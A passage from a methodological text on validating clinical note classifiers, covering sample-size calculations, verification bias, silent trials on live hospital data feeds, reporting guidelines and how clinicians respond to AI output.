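For a sensitivity of 0.90 within 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 after rounding up. At a prevalence of 2%, the clinic would have to enrol 139/0.02, or 6,950 patients, to find them. Precision and prevalence both change the total a great deal:

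| Margin around a sensitivity of 0.90 | Patients with the condition | Total at 2% prevalence | Total at 10% | Total at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 35 | 1,750 | 350 | 117 |
| ±0.05 | 139 | 6,950 | 1,390 | 464 |
| ±0.03 | 385 | 19,250 | 3,850 | 1,284 |

The 6,950 patients would contain 139 cases on average, so the actual number could be lower. To be about 90% sure of finding at least 139, the clinic should plan for roughly 7,750 patients. It can also extend enrolment if cases are rarer than expected, as long as whoever makes that decision sees only the number of cases and not how many the classifier found.

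Proving that a classifier meets a minimum takes many more patients. Suppose the clinic will adopt the software only if the whole confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 0.85. If the true sensitivity is 0.90, a study with 139 diabetes cases has about an even chance of success, because the interval will clear 0.85 only if the measured sensitivity is above about 0.90. An 80% chance requires about 363 diabetes cases, or some 18,000 patients in all.

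Estimates for subgroups are even less precise. If a fifth of the 139 cases involve an interpreter, the sensitivity estimate for them comes from about 28 people and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The sample is seldom too small to estimate specificity precisely. With more than 6,800 people free of diabetes, the clinic could measure a specificity of 96% to within about half a percentage point.

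### A perfect score from 22 patients

The formula breaks down when a classifier finds every case, because p × (1 − p) is then zero and the interval seems to have no width. Fennig, Amir and colleagues (2026) reported such a result in *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models*. Surgery can help people whose seizures start in one part of the brain and continue despite two suitable drugs, but doctors refer few of them. The researchers gave six language models archived Hebrew notes from an epilepsy clinic in Israel and asked which patients should be evaluated for surgery. They refined the instructions on 16 patients and tested them on 94 others. Each model's answer for a patient was the majority of three runs, and the six models then voted.

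The vote found every eligible patient, with a specificity of 0.96. Fennig and colleagues report 29 eligible patients, but that appears to be the count among all 110 people, including the 16 used to refine the instructions. Their accuracy figures fit 22 eligible patients among the other 94. For instance, one model's sensitivity of 0.95 is 21 out of 22, and no whole number out of 29 gives that figure.

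The study's confidence interval came from bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the patients it already had. Since the vote missed none of the 22 eligible patients, no resample could contain a miss, and the interval came out as 1.00 to 1.00. A better method is to work out how low the true sensitivity could be and still plausibly produce 22 successes in a row. If it were 0.85, the chance would be 0.85²², or about 3%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 1, so the vote could be missing three eligible patients in 20. Even with 29 successes out of 29, the lower limit would have been 0.88.

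The researchers excluded six patients whose notes ran to under 200 words or left out basic clinical characteristics, though such patients would also appear in live use. They broke tied votes in favour of the model that had scored best on the same 94 patients, so they had not fixed the voting rule before the test. They did not keep the answers from each of the three runs, so nobody can check how often a model's answers changed between runs. The neurologists who supplied the reference standard also worked from the notes, and if a note didn't establish that drugs had failed, both they and the models had to count the patient as ineligible. A patient whose drugs had failed but whose doctor never recorded it would therefore count as a correct negative.

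A prospective study in the same clinic would need 139 patients eligible for surgery to measure sensitivity to within 0.05. About 23% of the test patients were eligible, so this would take roughly 600 consecutive patients. The software is most useful for patients whom doctors have overlooked, and only 13 of the 110 test patients were eligible with no record that anyone had considered surgery. The same precision in that group would take nearly 1,200 patients.

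### Verification bias

Giving all 6,950 patients at the diabetes clinic a blood test is expensive, and more than 6,800 of the results would be negative. Testing only the people the classifier flags would cost less, but it would leave missed cases uncounted. The Maine researchers, for example, checked 200 flagged people and could calculate a positive predictive value, but they could not tell how many people with diabetes the software had missed. Verification bias arises when the classifier's answer affects who receives the reference standard and the team calculates accuracy only from those who did.

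Suppose a classifier processes the notes of 10,000 patients and flags 300. All 300 get the blood test, and 150 have diabetes. The clinic also tests a random 970 of the 9,700 unflagged patients and finds 4 with diabetes.

| | Diabetes | No diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all tested | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Unflagged, tested | 4 | 966 | 970 |
| Unflagged, estimated for everyone | 40 | 9,660 | 9,700 |

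Sensitivity is 150/154, or 97%, among the patients who had the test. But the clinic tested only one in ten unflagged patients, so the 4 missed cases represent about 40, and the corrected sensitivity is 150/190, or 79%. The same bias makes specificity too low. It is 966/1,116, or 87%, among the tested patients and 9,660/9,810, or 98.5%, after correction. The positive predictive value is 50% either way, because every flagged patient had the test.

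The correction is imprecise because it depends on only 4 cases. Finding 4 cases in a sample of this size is consistent with a true rate of about 1.1 to 10.5 per 1,000. The 9,700 unflagged patients could therefore include about 11 to 102 people with diabetes, which puts sensitivity between 60% and 93%. A clinic that needs a sensitivity of at least 85% could not tell whether the classifier meets its requirement.

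Testing 2,910 unflagged patients instead, and finding the expected 12 cases, would narrow the range to about 68% to 88%. The clinic can also make the estimate more precise by testing a larger share of the patients who score just below the threshold. If 30 of the 40 missed cases were among the 700 highest-scoring unflagged patients, testing 350 of those and 620 of the other 9,000 would cut the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases from about 19 to about 13, with the same 970 tests. The team then has to weight the two groups separately, counting each patient tested in the high-scoring group as 2 people and each tested in the other group as about 14.5.

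The calculation works only if the 970 patients are chosen at random. If doctors chose them because they looked unwell, the sample might contain 12 cases instead of 4, and multiplying by ten would give 120 missed cases and a sensitivity of 56%, which is too low. Refusals cause a similar problem, so the clinic should record how many selected patients never had the blood test and whether they differ from those who did.

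### What changed in the breast and lung studies

Xu and colleagues' biopsy results show how a locked threshold can fail even when the software still ranks patients well. They set a low threshold, below which a pathologist could skip the case, and a high one, above which the case would get priority. The numbers of cancers in this table are partly calculated from their percentages.

| | Archived biopsies | New biopsies |
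|---|---|---|
| Cases | 168 | 882 |
| Cases with cancer | about 27 | 212 |
| AUROC | 0.9997 | 0.975 |
| Share below the low threshold | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| Cancers below the low threshold | 0 | about 32 |
| Share above the high threshold | 13.1% | 0.7% |

Xu and colleagues describe excluding 76.9% of new cases as safe, but about one in 21 of the excluded cases was cancer, and the low threshold missed 15% of all cancers. Pathologists still read every biopsy as usual, because the software's output did not affect care.

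Part of the failure was predictable. The researchers had chosen the highest threshold that missed no archived cancer, which placed it just below the lowest score among about 27 cancers. If the new patients had been like the archived ones, each new cancer would have had about a 1 in 28 chance of scoring below the threshold, so about 8 of the 212 would have done so. The chance of 32 or more doing so would have been only about 1%. The scores had probably shifted, since about 22 of the 27 archived cancers scored above the high threshold but only 6 of the 212 new ones did. The reasons for such shifts are easier to investigate in a silent trial. A team can allow for the predictable part by using many more cases to choose the threshold, or by setting it somewhat below the highest value that misses no archived cancer.

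Some of the study's perfect results are based on very few patients. When distinguishing two types of breast cancer, the software set aside 78.8% of the new cases without missing any lobular cancers, but only 3 of the 156 patients had that type. It also "rescued" 100% of the cases in which the biopsy had wrongly shown no oestrogen receptors, but that figure is based on one case.

Guo and colleagues' AUROC rose on some tasks and fell on others.

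| Task in lung tissue | Archived AUROC | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant, biopsy | 0.970 | 0.992 |
| Benign or malignant, frozen section | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| Six tumour types | 0.911 | 0.868 |
| Spread to lymph nodes, judged from the main tumour | 0.975 | 0.849 |

The exclusion of 136 patients may partly explain the rise for biopsies. The fall for lymph nodes is too large to attribute to chance, as the confidence intervals do not overlap, although the archived test probably included only about 18 patients whose cancer had spread. Among the new patients, the software missed 8 of 86 whose cancer had spread and wrongly flagged 95 of 300 whose cancer had not. The false alarms were concentrated in invasive tumours. The software flagged 62 of 151 patients with invasive adenocarcinoma that had not spread, but only 4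 of 107 with very early tumours. Guo and colleagues conclude that the software responds to aggressive-looking tissue, which does not always mean that the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. They did this analysis to explain the fall, and some groups are tiny, so the pattern needs confirming in other patients.

### What STARD-AI asks for

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) adapted the STARD 2015 checklist for AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They describe the result as the minimum criteria for a complete report. The first items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* are to identify the work as an AI-centred accuracy study and to give at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract. The introduction should state the software's intended use, whether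 it is new or established, how it fits into an existing or new workflow, and the study's objectives and hypotheses. A team that has written down the decision its classifier will support will already have most of this information.

Several items on the STARD 2015 reporting checklist correspond to decisions made in the protocol. Researchers who follow it report how they determined the sample size, how they handled missing and inconclusive results, whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, and whether the assessors knew the test's results. They also include a diagram of patients' progress through the study, a registration number and where to find the full protocol. The EQUATOR Network, which maintains a library of reporting guidelines, advises researchers to publish the completed checklist as a supplement so that readers can find each item.

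A reporting checklist such as STARD 2015 covers what researchers disclose, so a weak study can satisfy it by describing its weaknesses accurately. Disclosure still matters for thresholds, because the checklist asks researchers to separate those they set in advance from those they explored afterwards. Guo and colleagues call their thresholds "locked operating points", but their account of how they chose them shows that they set only the target in advance.

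## Running the classifier silently on live records

A silent trial can help explain failures like that of the breast biopsy threshold, because the hospital can keep a copy of everything the classifier received. The team can then trace a wrong answer to the patient, the wording of the note or a fault in the software that delivered the note.

### From a filed note to a stored score

*Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. The system runs a successor to the opioid classifier tested at Loyola and Rush.

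Suppose a doctor there files an admission note at 10:02 that mentions heroin misuse. Software that links the hospital's systems sends a copy to a program on a rented cloud computer, which saves the note and acknowledges receipt. A script collects new notes every 15 minutes, so this one might wait until 10:15. The script extracts the text and passes it to cTAKES, a free program that finds medical terms and gives each a code from a national vocabulary. "Heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" have different codes. The system stores the codes with the patient's identifier and the time of the note.

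It then joins the codes from every note filed in the patient's first 24 hours into one sequence, which the neural network converts into a probability of opioid misuse. The probability goes into a table, along with whether it passes the threshold of 0.05. In ordinary use, the record software requests this result whenever a clinician opens the patient's chart, and a positive result triggers an alert recommending an addiction consultation. In a silent trial, the hospital leaves the alert switched off.

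Some design choices could affect accuracy. The team trained the network on all notes from the first 24 hours, but a doctor may open the chart after three hours, when only one or two notes exist. They also left cTAKES's negation detector off, so "denies heroin use" may produce the same code as "heroin use". To investigate such problems, a trial needs to store the exact text behind each score, the software version, and the times when the clinician filed the note, the system received it and the score appeared.

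Live data feeds also fail. The Wisconsin team's target was 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent trial at the University of Michigan in which a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers stopped the software from running on 10 of 356 days, an availability of about 97%. A hospital also needs permission to move patients' data before a silent trial can start. In Wisconsin, security approval for the exchange between two companies' cloud services caused the longest delay, and setting up acceptable monitoring took another six months.

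The Wisconsin team checked accuracy on older records, with a physician reviewing 100 hospital stays from 2021 ahead of a launch planned for January 2023. The team had deliberately included extra patients with diagnosis codes for substance use. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 92%, consistent with correct results for 13 of 14 patients with opioid misuse and 79 of 86 without it. The lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 66%.

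Such a small test provides little information about the workload. Based on earlier tests on archived records, the predicted workload was 26 alerts per 1,000 patients, which the addiction team considered manageable. If 3% of inpatients misuse opioids, as the researchers expected, a specificity of 92% would mean about 105 alerts per 1,000. The extra high-risk patients probably made specificity look worse than it would be across the hospital, so the true number may be well below 105. The team could measure it by counting alerts on consecutive live patients for a few weeks. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would take longer because it requires about 139 patients with opioid misuse. Finding that many would take some 4,600 admissions, or roughly 11 months at the rate the team planned for its later study.

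The scores also have to stay hidden from doctors, since a doctor who sees one may order a test or consultation that changes the outcome. At Michigan, only the researchers could open them. A researcher may notice that the classifier has flagged a patient in danger whom the ward has overlooked, so the protocol should state who would contact the ward. Reviewing the scores only after patients have gone home avoids this problem, but the team will be slower to notice faults.

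### Splitting a fall in accuracy into two parts

When a classifier is less accurate in a live test than in an archived one, two things have usually changed at once. Time has passed, so the patients and the way clinicians work may be different, and the data arrive by a different route. Researchers normally take archived data from a research warehouse, a tidied copy of the hospital's records that at Michigan runs between a day and a week behind. A live classifier needs data sooner, so the Michigan team built a second feed with delays of under eight hours.

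Ötles and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Their model uses structured data, such as drugs, laboratory results and ward locations, to estimate each day which inpatients will develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They ran the model silently on 26,864 stays from July 2020 to June 2021, then extracted the same stays from the warehouse and scored them again with the same model. This method would work equally well for a model that uses notes.

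| Stays | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in time, and the last two only in the source of the data. The total fall is therefore

(earlier warehouse − later warehouse) + (later warehouse − live)

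which for the AUROC is

(0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

On the warehouse data, the model ranked patients slightly better in the later year, but the live feed lowered its ranking performance by 0.016, which more than cancelled that gain. The Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened mainly with time. It rose by 0.023 with time and by only 0.003 because of the feed.

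Only 157 patients developed the infection in the first year and 188 in the second, and the confidence interval for the total fall in AUROC runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the model may not have become worse. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling each dataset separately. Since the same stays appear in both later datasets, resampling them as pairs would probably have measured the effect of the feed more precisely.

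Small changes in AUROC can also come with a larger change in workload. At the team's chosen threshold, the positive predictive value fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients per infection instead of 28. The model's scores were also much too high to use as probabilities, although the researchers call its calibration fair. Its Brier score was 0.163, whereas giving every patient the average risk of 0.6% would have produced a score of about 0.006 (lower is better).

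To find the cause, the team then replaced one group of inputs at a time in the live data with the warehouse values and measured how much accuracy returned. On the first five months of data, swapping in each patient's medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. Swapping in the drugs from the current stay added 0.005, and ward locations added 0.003. The two routes processed the same location information differently, which programmers can fix. Other inputs change later. For example, doctors often cancel or alter drug orders, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The researchers replaced drug orders with records of drugs given, which arrive later but change less.

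Some of the gap between the model's accuracy on live and warehouse data comes from leakage, because the warehouse version of a record contains corrections that nobody had at the time of prediction. Some also comes from days on which the software failed. In 46 stays, the model's highest live score differed from its highest warehouse score by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many failed days.

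To apply the method to notes, a team would store the text the classifier received, extract the same notes from the archive a few months later, and score both versions. The archived versions may include later additions, and some notes may never have reached the classifier. If the classifier is a language model, its answers can vary between runs, so the team should also score the stored text twice to avoid mistaking random variation for a fault in the feed.

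### Models that failed because of the data source

A change of data source can reduce a model's performance far more than it did at Michigan. *Silent Prospective Validation Reveals Performance Gap from Published Model* (2025), an abstract from the American Medical Informatics Association's annual meeting, reports a test at Vanderbilt University Medical Center of a published model that predicts blood clots in hospital patients. The model's AUROC was 0.89 on Vanderbilt's research database, but 0.58 when the team reran it on the same 194,876 admissions using data from Clarity, a reporting database for Epic records.

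Because the admissions were identical, changes in patients or clinical practice cannot explain any of the fall. Refitting the model to the Clarity data raised the AUROC to 0.83, so those data probably still held most of the information in a different form. The abstract does not identify which inputs differed. Despite the paper's title, the test compared two stored databases covering admissions from January 2018 to May 2022, so the result does not show how the model would perform on a live feed. But a hospital can run the same comparison cheaply before it builds a feed.

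A change in file format caused a Toronto model to fail. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested software that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on archived images and 0.50 in a silent trial from August to December 2020, when it flagged every kidney. The team first suspected differences in the patients, because the infants in the trial were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the archived images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model processed them raised the AUROC to 0.85.

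The researchers had now used the trial's patients to find the fault, so they needed new patients to show that they had fixed it. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91. Performance at the model's decision threshold did not recover as well. In the first trial, the repaired model had a specificity of 0.32, compared with 0.69 on the archive, so it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the kidneys that did not need surgery. Specificity in the second trial was 0.54.

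A feed can also damage notes by cutting off long ones, removing the line breaks that separate "family history" from "current problems", or including formatting codes in the text. If the classifier suddenly flags everybody or nobody, that is a strong sign of such a fault, and the team should check the files before looking for changes in the patients.

### Twelve models at Stanford

Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, silently ran twelve models at Stanford's hospital between 11 January and 15 February 2023. When a clinician signed an order for a blood test, a model predicted whether one of its results would be abnormal. Software later paired the stored score with the laboratory's result, so labelling took almost no effort, which is rarely possible for a diagnosis in a note. The models used structured data, and the researchers had trained them on tests from 2015 to 2021.

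| Result predicted | Archived AUROC | Live AUROC | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Haematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
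| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

All twelve models scored lower on live records than on archived ones, by an average of about 0.05. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, and the results aren't independent because the models shared patients and a data feed. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to lower all twelve scores.

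Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes: changes over time, inputs that looked available in the archive but were missing at the moment of the order, and imperfect matching between the two data sources. They did not extract the 2023 orders again from the archive, so they can't divide the fall in accuracy by cause as the Michigan team did. Patients having a magnesium test were also older in the live sample, with an average age of 62 compared with 53 in the archived one. The researchers recommend using accuracy from the silent trial, instead of the archived figure, to decide whether to put a model into use.

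### The immunotherapy system on archived and live notes

In the first phase of their work on immunotherapy side effects, Gallifant and colleagues compared seven language models in several set-ups on the 263 archived notes. The best combination used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Repeating the key steps three times raised the F1 for detecting a current side effect from 0.78 to 0.92 and roughly doubled the cost, to about 2 cents a note. The 0.92 is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same 263 notes to choose the best combination and to score it.

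In the second phase, from May to July 2025, the system ran each morning on new notes, including radiology reports, emergency records and discharge summaries, about patients who had received immunotherapy in the past year. The researchers scored 36 labels for each of the 884 notes. For each of six side effects, the labels recorded the severity, whether the clinician attributed it to the drug, and how certain the clinician was, with separate labels for current and past events. The live F1 was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past events. Both scores cover all three kinds of label, so neither is directly comparable with the archived 0.92 for detection alone.

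Two kinds of label allow a closer comparison.

| Label | Archived F1, current events | Archived F1, past events | Live F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to the drug | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Certainty stated | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

F1 therefore fell by about 0.15 for attribution and 0.13 for certainty. The comparison is still imperfect because the live figures appear to combine current and past events, and the table of live scores doesn't specify whether F1 is the average for "present" and "absent", as it is in the table of archived scores. The study gives no separate live F1 for detecting a side effect. All the live labels together scored 0.76, and attribution and certainty both scored higher than that, which suggests that detection scored nearer 0.7.

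Much of the fall could be due to a smaller share of notes describing a side effect, even if the system was just as accurate. A system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has an averaged F1 of 0.92 if 300 of 1,000 notes describe a side effect, but 0.80 if only 50 do. The archived notes may well have included a higher proportion describing side effects than the live notes, as collections for developing software often do. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for both sets would have shown whether the system had become less accurate.

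The researchers refined the system's instructions using 26 notes, all from patients with pneumonitis (inflammation of the lungs), and the system detected current pneumonitis with an F1 of 0.96 on the archived test notes. In the live phase, pneumonitis had the lowest F1 of the six side effects, at 0.71, and thyroiditis had the highest, at 0.81. The instructions may have suited the archive's descriptions of pneumonitis too closely, though with only six side effects the order could be chance.

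The live labels also have weaknesses. A research assistant labelled most of the notes alone, but agreed closely with an oncologist on the 102 notes they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.91 for whether a side effect was present. The researchers also measured how often reviewers overrode the system's answers, which suggests that reviewers could see them. If so, they may have accepted some wrong answers, which would make the true live accuracy even lower than reported.

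By the time the study appeared in October 2026, much stronger models than GPT-4.1-mini were available. A hospital that switched to one would need a new silent trial, because a result from 2025 applies only to the model and instructions that produced it.

### An AUROC that fell while another measure rose

Razavian, Major and colleagues (2020), in *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, describe a model that New York University's hospitals used in the first months of the pandemic to find patients who might safely go home. It predicted which patients would have no serious setback, such as intensive care, heavy oxygen support or death, in the next 96 hours. From the archived test to live use, its AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.868, while its precision-recall area rose from 0.886 to 0.908. The precision-recall area is roughly the average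 positive predictive value as the threshold is lowered to include more of the true cases.

The positive predictive value probably rose because the model was predicting a good outcome, and good outcomes were more common in live use. The share of patients with a setback fell from 51.6% in the archive to 44.0% in live use. Positive predictive value tends to rise when the predicted outcome becomes more common.

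The fall in AUROC probably has a similar explanation. Patients on ventilators or other heavy oxygen support are easy to identify as not ready to leave, so including them raises the AUROC. The model's AUROC on archived records was only 0.781 without predictions made while patients needed such support. About 46% of archived patients needed more oxygen support than a simple nasal tube at some point, compared with 35% of live ones, so the live group contained fewer easy cases, and the model may have been no worse at judging the difficult ones.

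The confidence interval for the live AUROC, 0.868 to 0.869, is far too narrow. The researchers treated 109,913 predictions as independent observations, but these came from only 445 patients, with a new prediction every half hour. They should have resampled patients rather than predictions.

The live test was not silent, because clinicians could see the scores from its first day, 15 May 2020, and may have acted on some of them. In a silent step before the test, medical students and physicians reviewed the charts of 30 patients whom the model had marked as low risk, and judged 23 of the predictions clinically valid. Most of the other patients had a separate problem that the model did not account for, such as an untreated dental abscess. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this, because the model could correctly predict that a patient would avoid the setbacks it covered even though the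 patient was not ready to go home.

### Changes in the notes themselves

Changes in how clinicians write can also make a classifier that works on notes less accurate. Suppose a cancer clinic adds the line "Pneumonitis, colitis, hepatitis: none reported" to its template. A word search for these conditions would then flag every patient, while a classifier that handles negation well would be unaffected. During a silent trial, the team can watch for such changes by plotting the average note length and the share of patients flagged each week.

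A broader change comes from ambient AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the clinician to edit. Patients say "high blood pressure" where a doctor might write "hypertension", so drafts may contain more everyday language. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 draft sections with the versions that clinicians finalised at the University of California, Irvine, in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. Clinicians cut everyday terms by 28% and clinical terms by 29%, so they mostly shortened the drafts. They directly replaced an everyday term with its clinical equivalent in only 5.8% of sections.

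The finalised notes still contained about 2.7 million everyday terms. Clinicians also differed in how much they changed their drafts. Of 207 with enough notes to classify, 28 rewrote their drafts heavily and 4 left them almost untouched. A classifier could therefore receive quite differently worded notes from two doctors about similar patients. Converting terms to codes, as the Wisconsin system does, should help wherever the vocabulary lists the everyday phrase as a synonym.

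Clinicians also change how certain a draft sounds. For example, a clinician might change "the patient has viral infection" to "the patient likely has viral infection". Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied 62,811 sections from two companies' scribes. In passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained words such as "likely" or "may" where there had been none, and 3,135 lost all such words. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The comparison leaves out 216,199 draft sentences that clinicians deleted, so it doesn't show whether the final notes were more cautious overall than the drafts.

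The immunotherapy system, for example, has separate labels for "possible" and "probable" side effects. If the feed delivers the draft before the doctor has edited it, the system could record a suspicion as a firm diagnosis.

Both studies show that the wording changes, but neither ran a classifier on the notes to measure how much accuracy changes. They also compared drafts with edited drafts, not with notes that doctors had written without a scribe. In a silent trial, a hospital could measure the effect of editing by scoring both the draft and the signed version of each note. To measure the effect of using a scribe, it could compare accuracy on the notes of clinicians with and without one, preferably after choosing at random who gets one first, because doctors who volunteer for new software may already write differently from their colleagues.

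### What 75 silent trials left unmeasured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 to find its 75 trials. Researchers gave different reasons for running the trials and reported different things, which makes the results hard to compare. On-site checks against the clinical truth were scarce, and the review also found less discussion of how people would use the software and whether staff and others affected had a say in it.

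The time needed to label records by hand may help explain why so few trials check whether the classifier is right. Running the immunotherapy system on all 884 live notes cost about $18.50. Research staff working unaided in the study's last phase took a median of 428 seconds to label a note, and at that rate labelling all 884 would take about 105 hours. A team with less time could label a random sample of flagged and unflagged notes and weight the results, as in a prospective accuracy study.

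In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others did not report how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, but an international project called CANAIRI is developing some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts AI software. Such a rule would achieve little if a hospital could satisfy it with an AUROC calculated against billing codes.

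A silent trial can answer some practical questions about using the software even though clinicians don't see its output. Kwong and colleagues found that an untrained user needed less than a minute on average to load a kidney scan and get a prediction. They also calculated accuracy separately by sex, ultrasound machine and postal area, and gave families a questionnaire about the use of AI in their child's care. The answers showed that families did not understand how the clinic would use the model, and the team took this into account when designing the final screen.

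## Measuring what clinicians do with the output

A silent trial measures how often a classifier is right. Once clinicians can see the output, patients' care depends on how often the clinicians are right when they use it. The two rates can differ widely, because clinicians already have an opinion about the patient, may never look at the output, and may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

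Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a condition. Working alone, the doctor would diagnose 40 of the 50 and wrongly diagnose 50 of the other 950. The table shows what might happen with each of two classifiers.

| | Classifier alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier that the doctor ignores | 45 found, 95 wrongly flagged | 40 found, 50 wrongly diagnosed | 40 found, 50 wrongly diagnosed |
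| Mediocre classifier that the doctor partly trusts | 30 found, 190 wrongly flagged | 40 found, 50 wrongly diagnosed | 35 found, 80 wrongly diagnosed |

The good classifier is more sensitive than the doctor but does not change any diagnoses. The mediocre one fails to flag 16 of the 40 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed, and the doctor, reassured by the missing flag, misses 8 of them. It also flags 6 of the 10 patients whom the doctor would have missed, and the doctor accepts 3 of those flags. The number of patients diagnosed therefore falls from 40 to 35.

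Which patients the software gets right also matters. If a doctor misses 10 cases, a classifier that finds 30 cases, including 8 of those 10, could add more than one that finds 45, including only 5 of them.

### What to record

The imaginary diabetes clinic, where a flag on the appointment screen suggests an HbA1c blood test, could record the following for each patient.

| What to record | How the clinic could do it |
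|---|---|
| Whether the doctor saw the output | Log each time the flag appears on an open screen |
| When the doctor saw it | Compare that time with the time of the blood test order |
| Whether the doctor followed it | Match flags to orders, with a separate category for partial responses |
| What it changed | Compare the order with the doctor's earlier plan, or with orders in a group that sees no flags |
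| The time taken | Measure the length of the appointment, including time spent dismissing flags |
| Errors when the output was wrong | Count unnecessary tests after false alarms, and missed cases after no flag appeared |

Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients have undiagnosed diabetes, and the doctors alone would test 60 of them. The classifier flags 80 of the 100. The doctors see the flag for 60 of those 80 and order tests for 50 of them. They would have tested 36 of the 60 anyway, so the flags add only 14 cases, and the doctors find 74 of the 100. If they had seen and followed every flag, they would have found all 80 flagged patients and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 92.

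The clinic can count every figure in that calculation except the 36, because nobody can observe what a doctor would have done if the flag had not appeared. The clinic can ask doctors to record a plan before they see the flag, but this takes time, and committing to a plan may make a doctor less willing to change it. Alternatively, it can compare doctors or patients who have the software with those who don't, which requires a more formal study.

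### Study designs

In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of past cases whose answers the researchers already know. Every clinician sees the same cases, so differences in patients cannot explain the results. But the clinicians have no patients waiting, their mistakes harm no one, and somebody has already gathered the relevant facts into a written case. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes a study in which 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again on the same day with a language model's suggestions. Some doctors might have improved on a second reading without the model's help. The researchers also barred them from looking anything up before the assisted round, so the study compared assisted doctors with doctors who had no reference books.

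In a crossover trial, each clinician works both with and without the software, so differences in skill between clinicians don't distort the comparison. Researchers randomise the order and use different cases for each condition, so that practice and memory don't favour one of them. Clinicians can still carry over what they learn from the software into the unassisted half. Most crossover trials use past cases, so they share the artificial setting of a reader study.

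Observing live use captures interruptions, time pressure and clinicians who never open the software, but it often lacks a sound comparison. Before their randomised trial, Gallifant and colleagues watched two research coordinators use the immunotherapy system for three months. The coordinators averaged 161 seconds per note, against an estimated 600 seconds without help, or about 3.7 times as fast. In the randomised trial, staff with help were only about 1.8 times as fast.

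Researchers can also run randomised trials of the software in live use. If they randomise patients, a doctor will treat some with the software and others without it, and may apply lessons from the first group to the second. Randomising doctors or whole clinics reduces this problem but requires far more patients, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results.

### Phase 3 of the immunotherapy study

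Gallifant and colleagues ran a crossover trial with 16 research coordinators and a research nurse. After an hour of training, each person labelled 20 archived notes, half with the system and half without. The system filled in its suggested labels and highlighted the passages it had relied on. Staff used a spreadsheet for the unassisted notes.

The median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the estimated saving was 2.7 minutes (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between staff. Some of the saving may have come from the new interface, which had keyboard shortcuts and a note viewer that the spreadsheet lacked. A third group using the interface without the suggestions would have shown how much.

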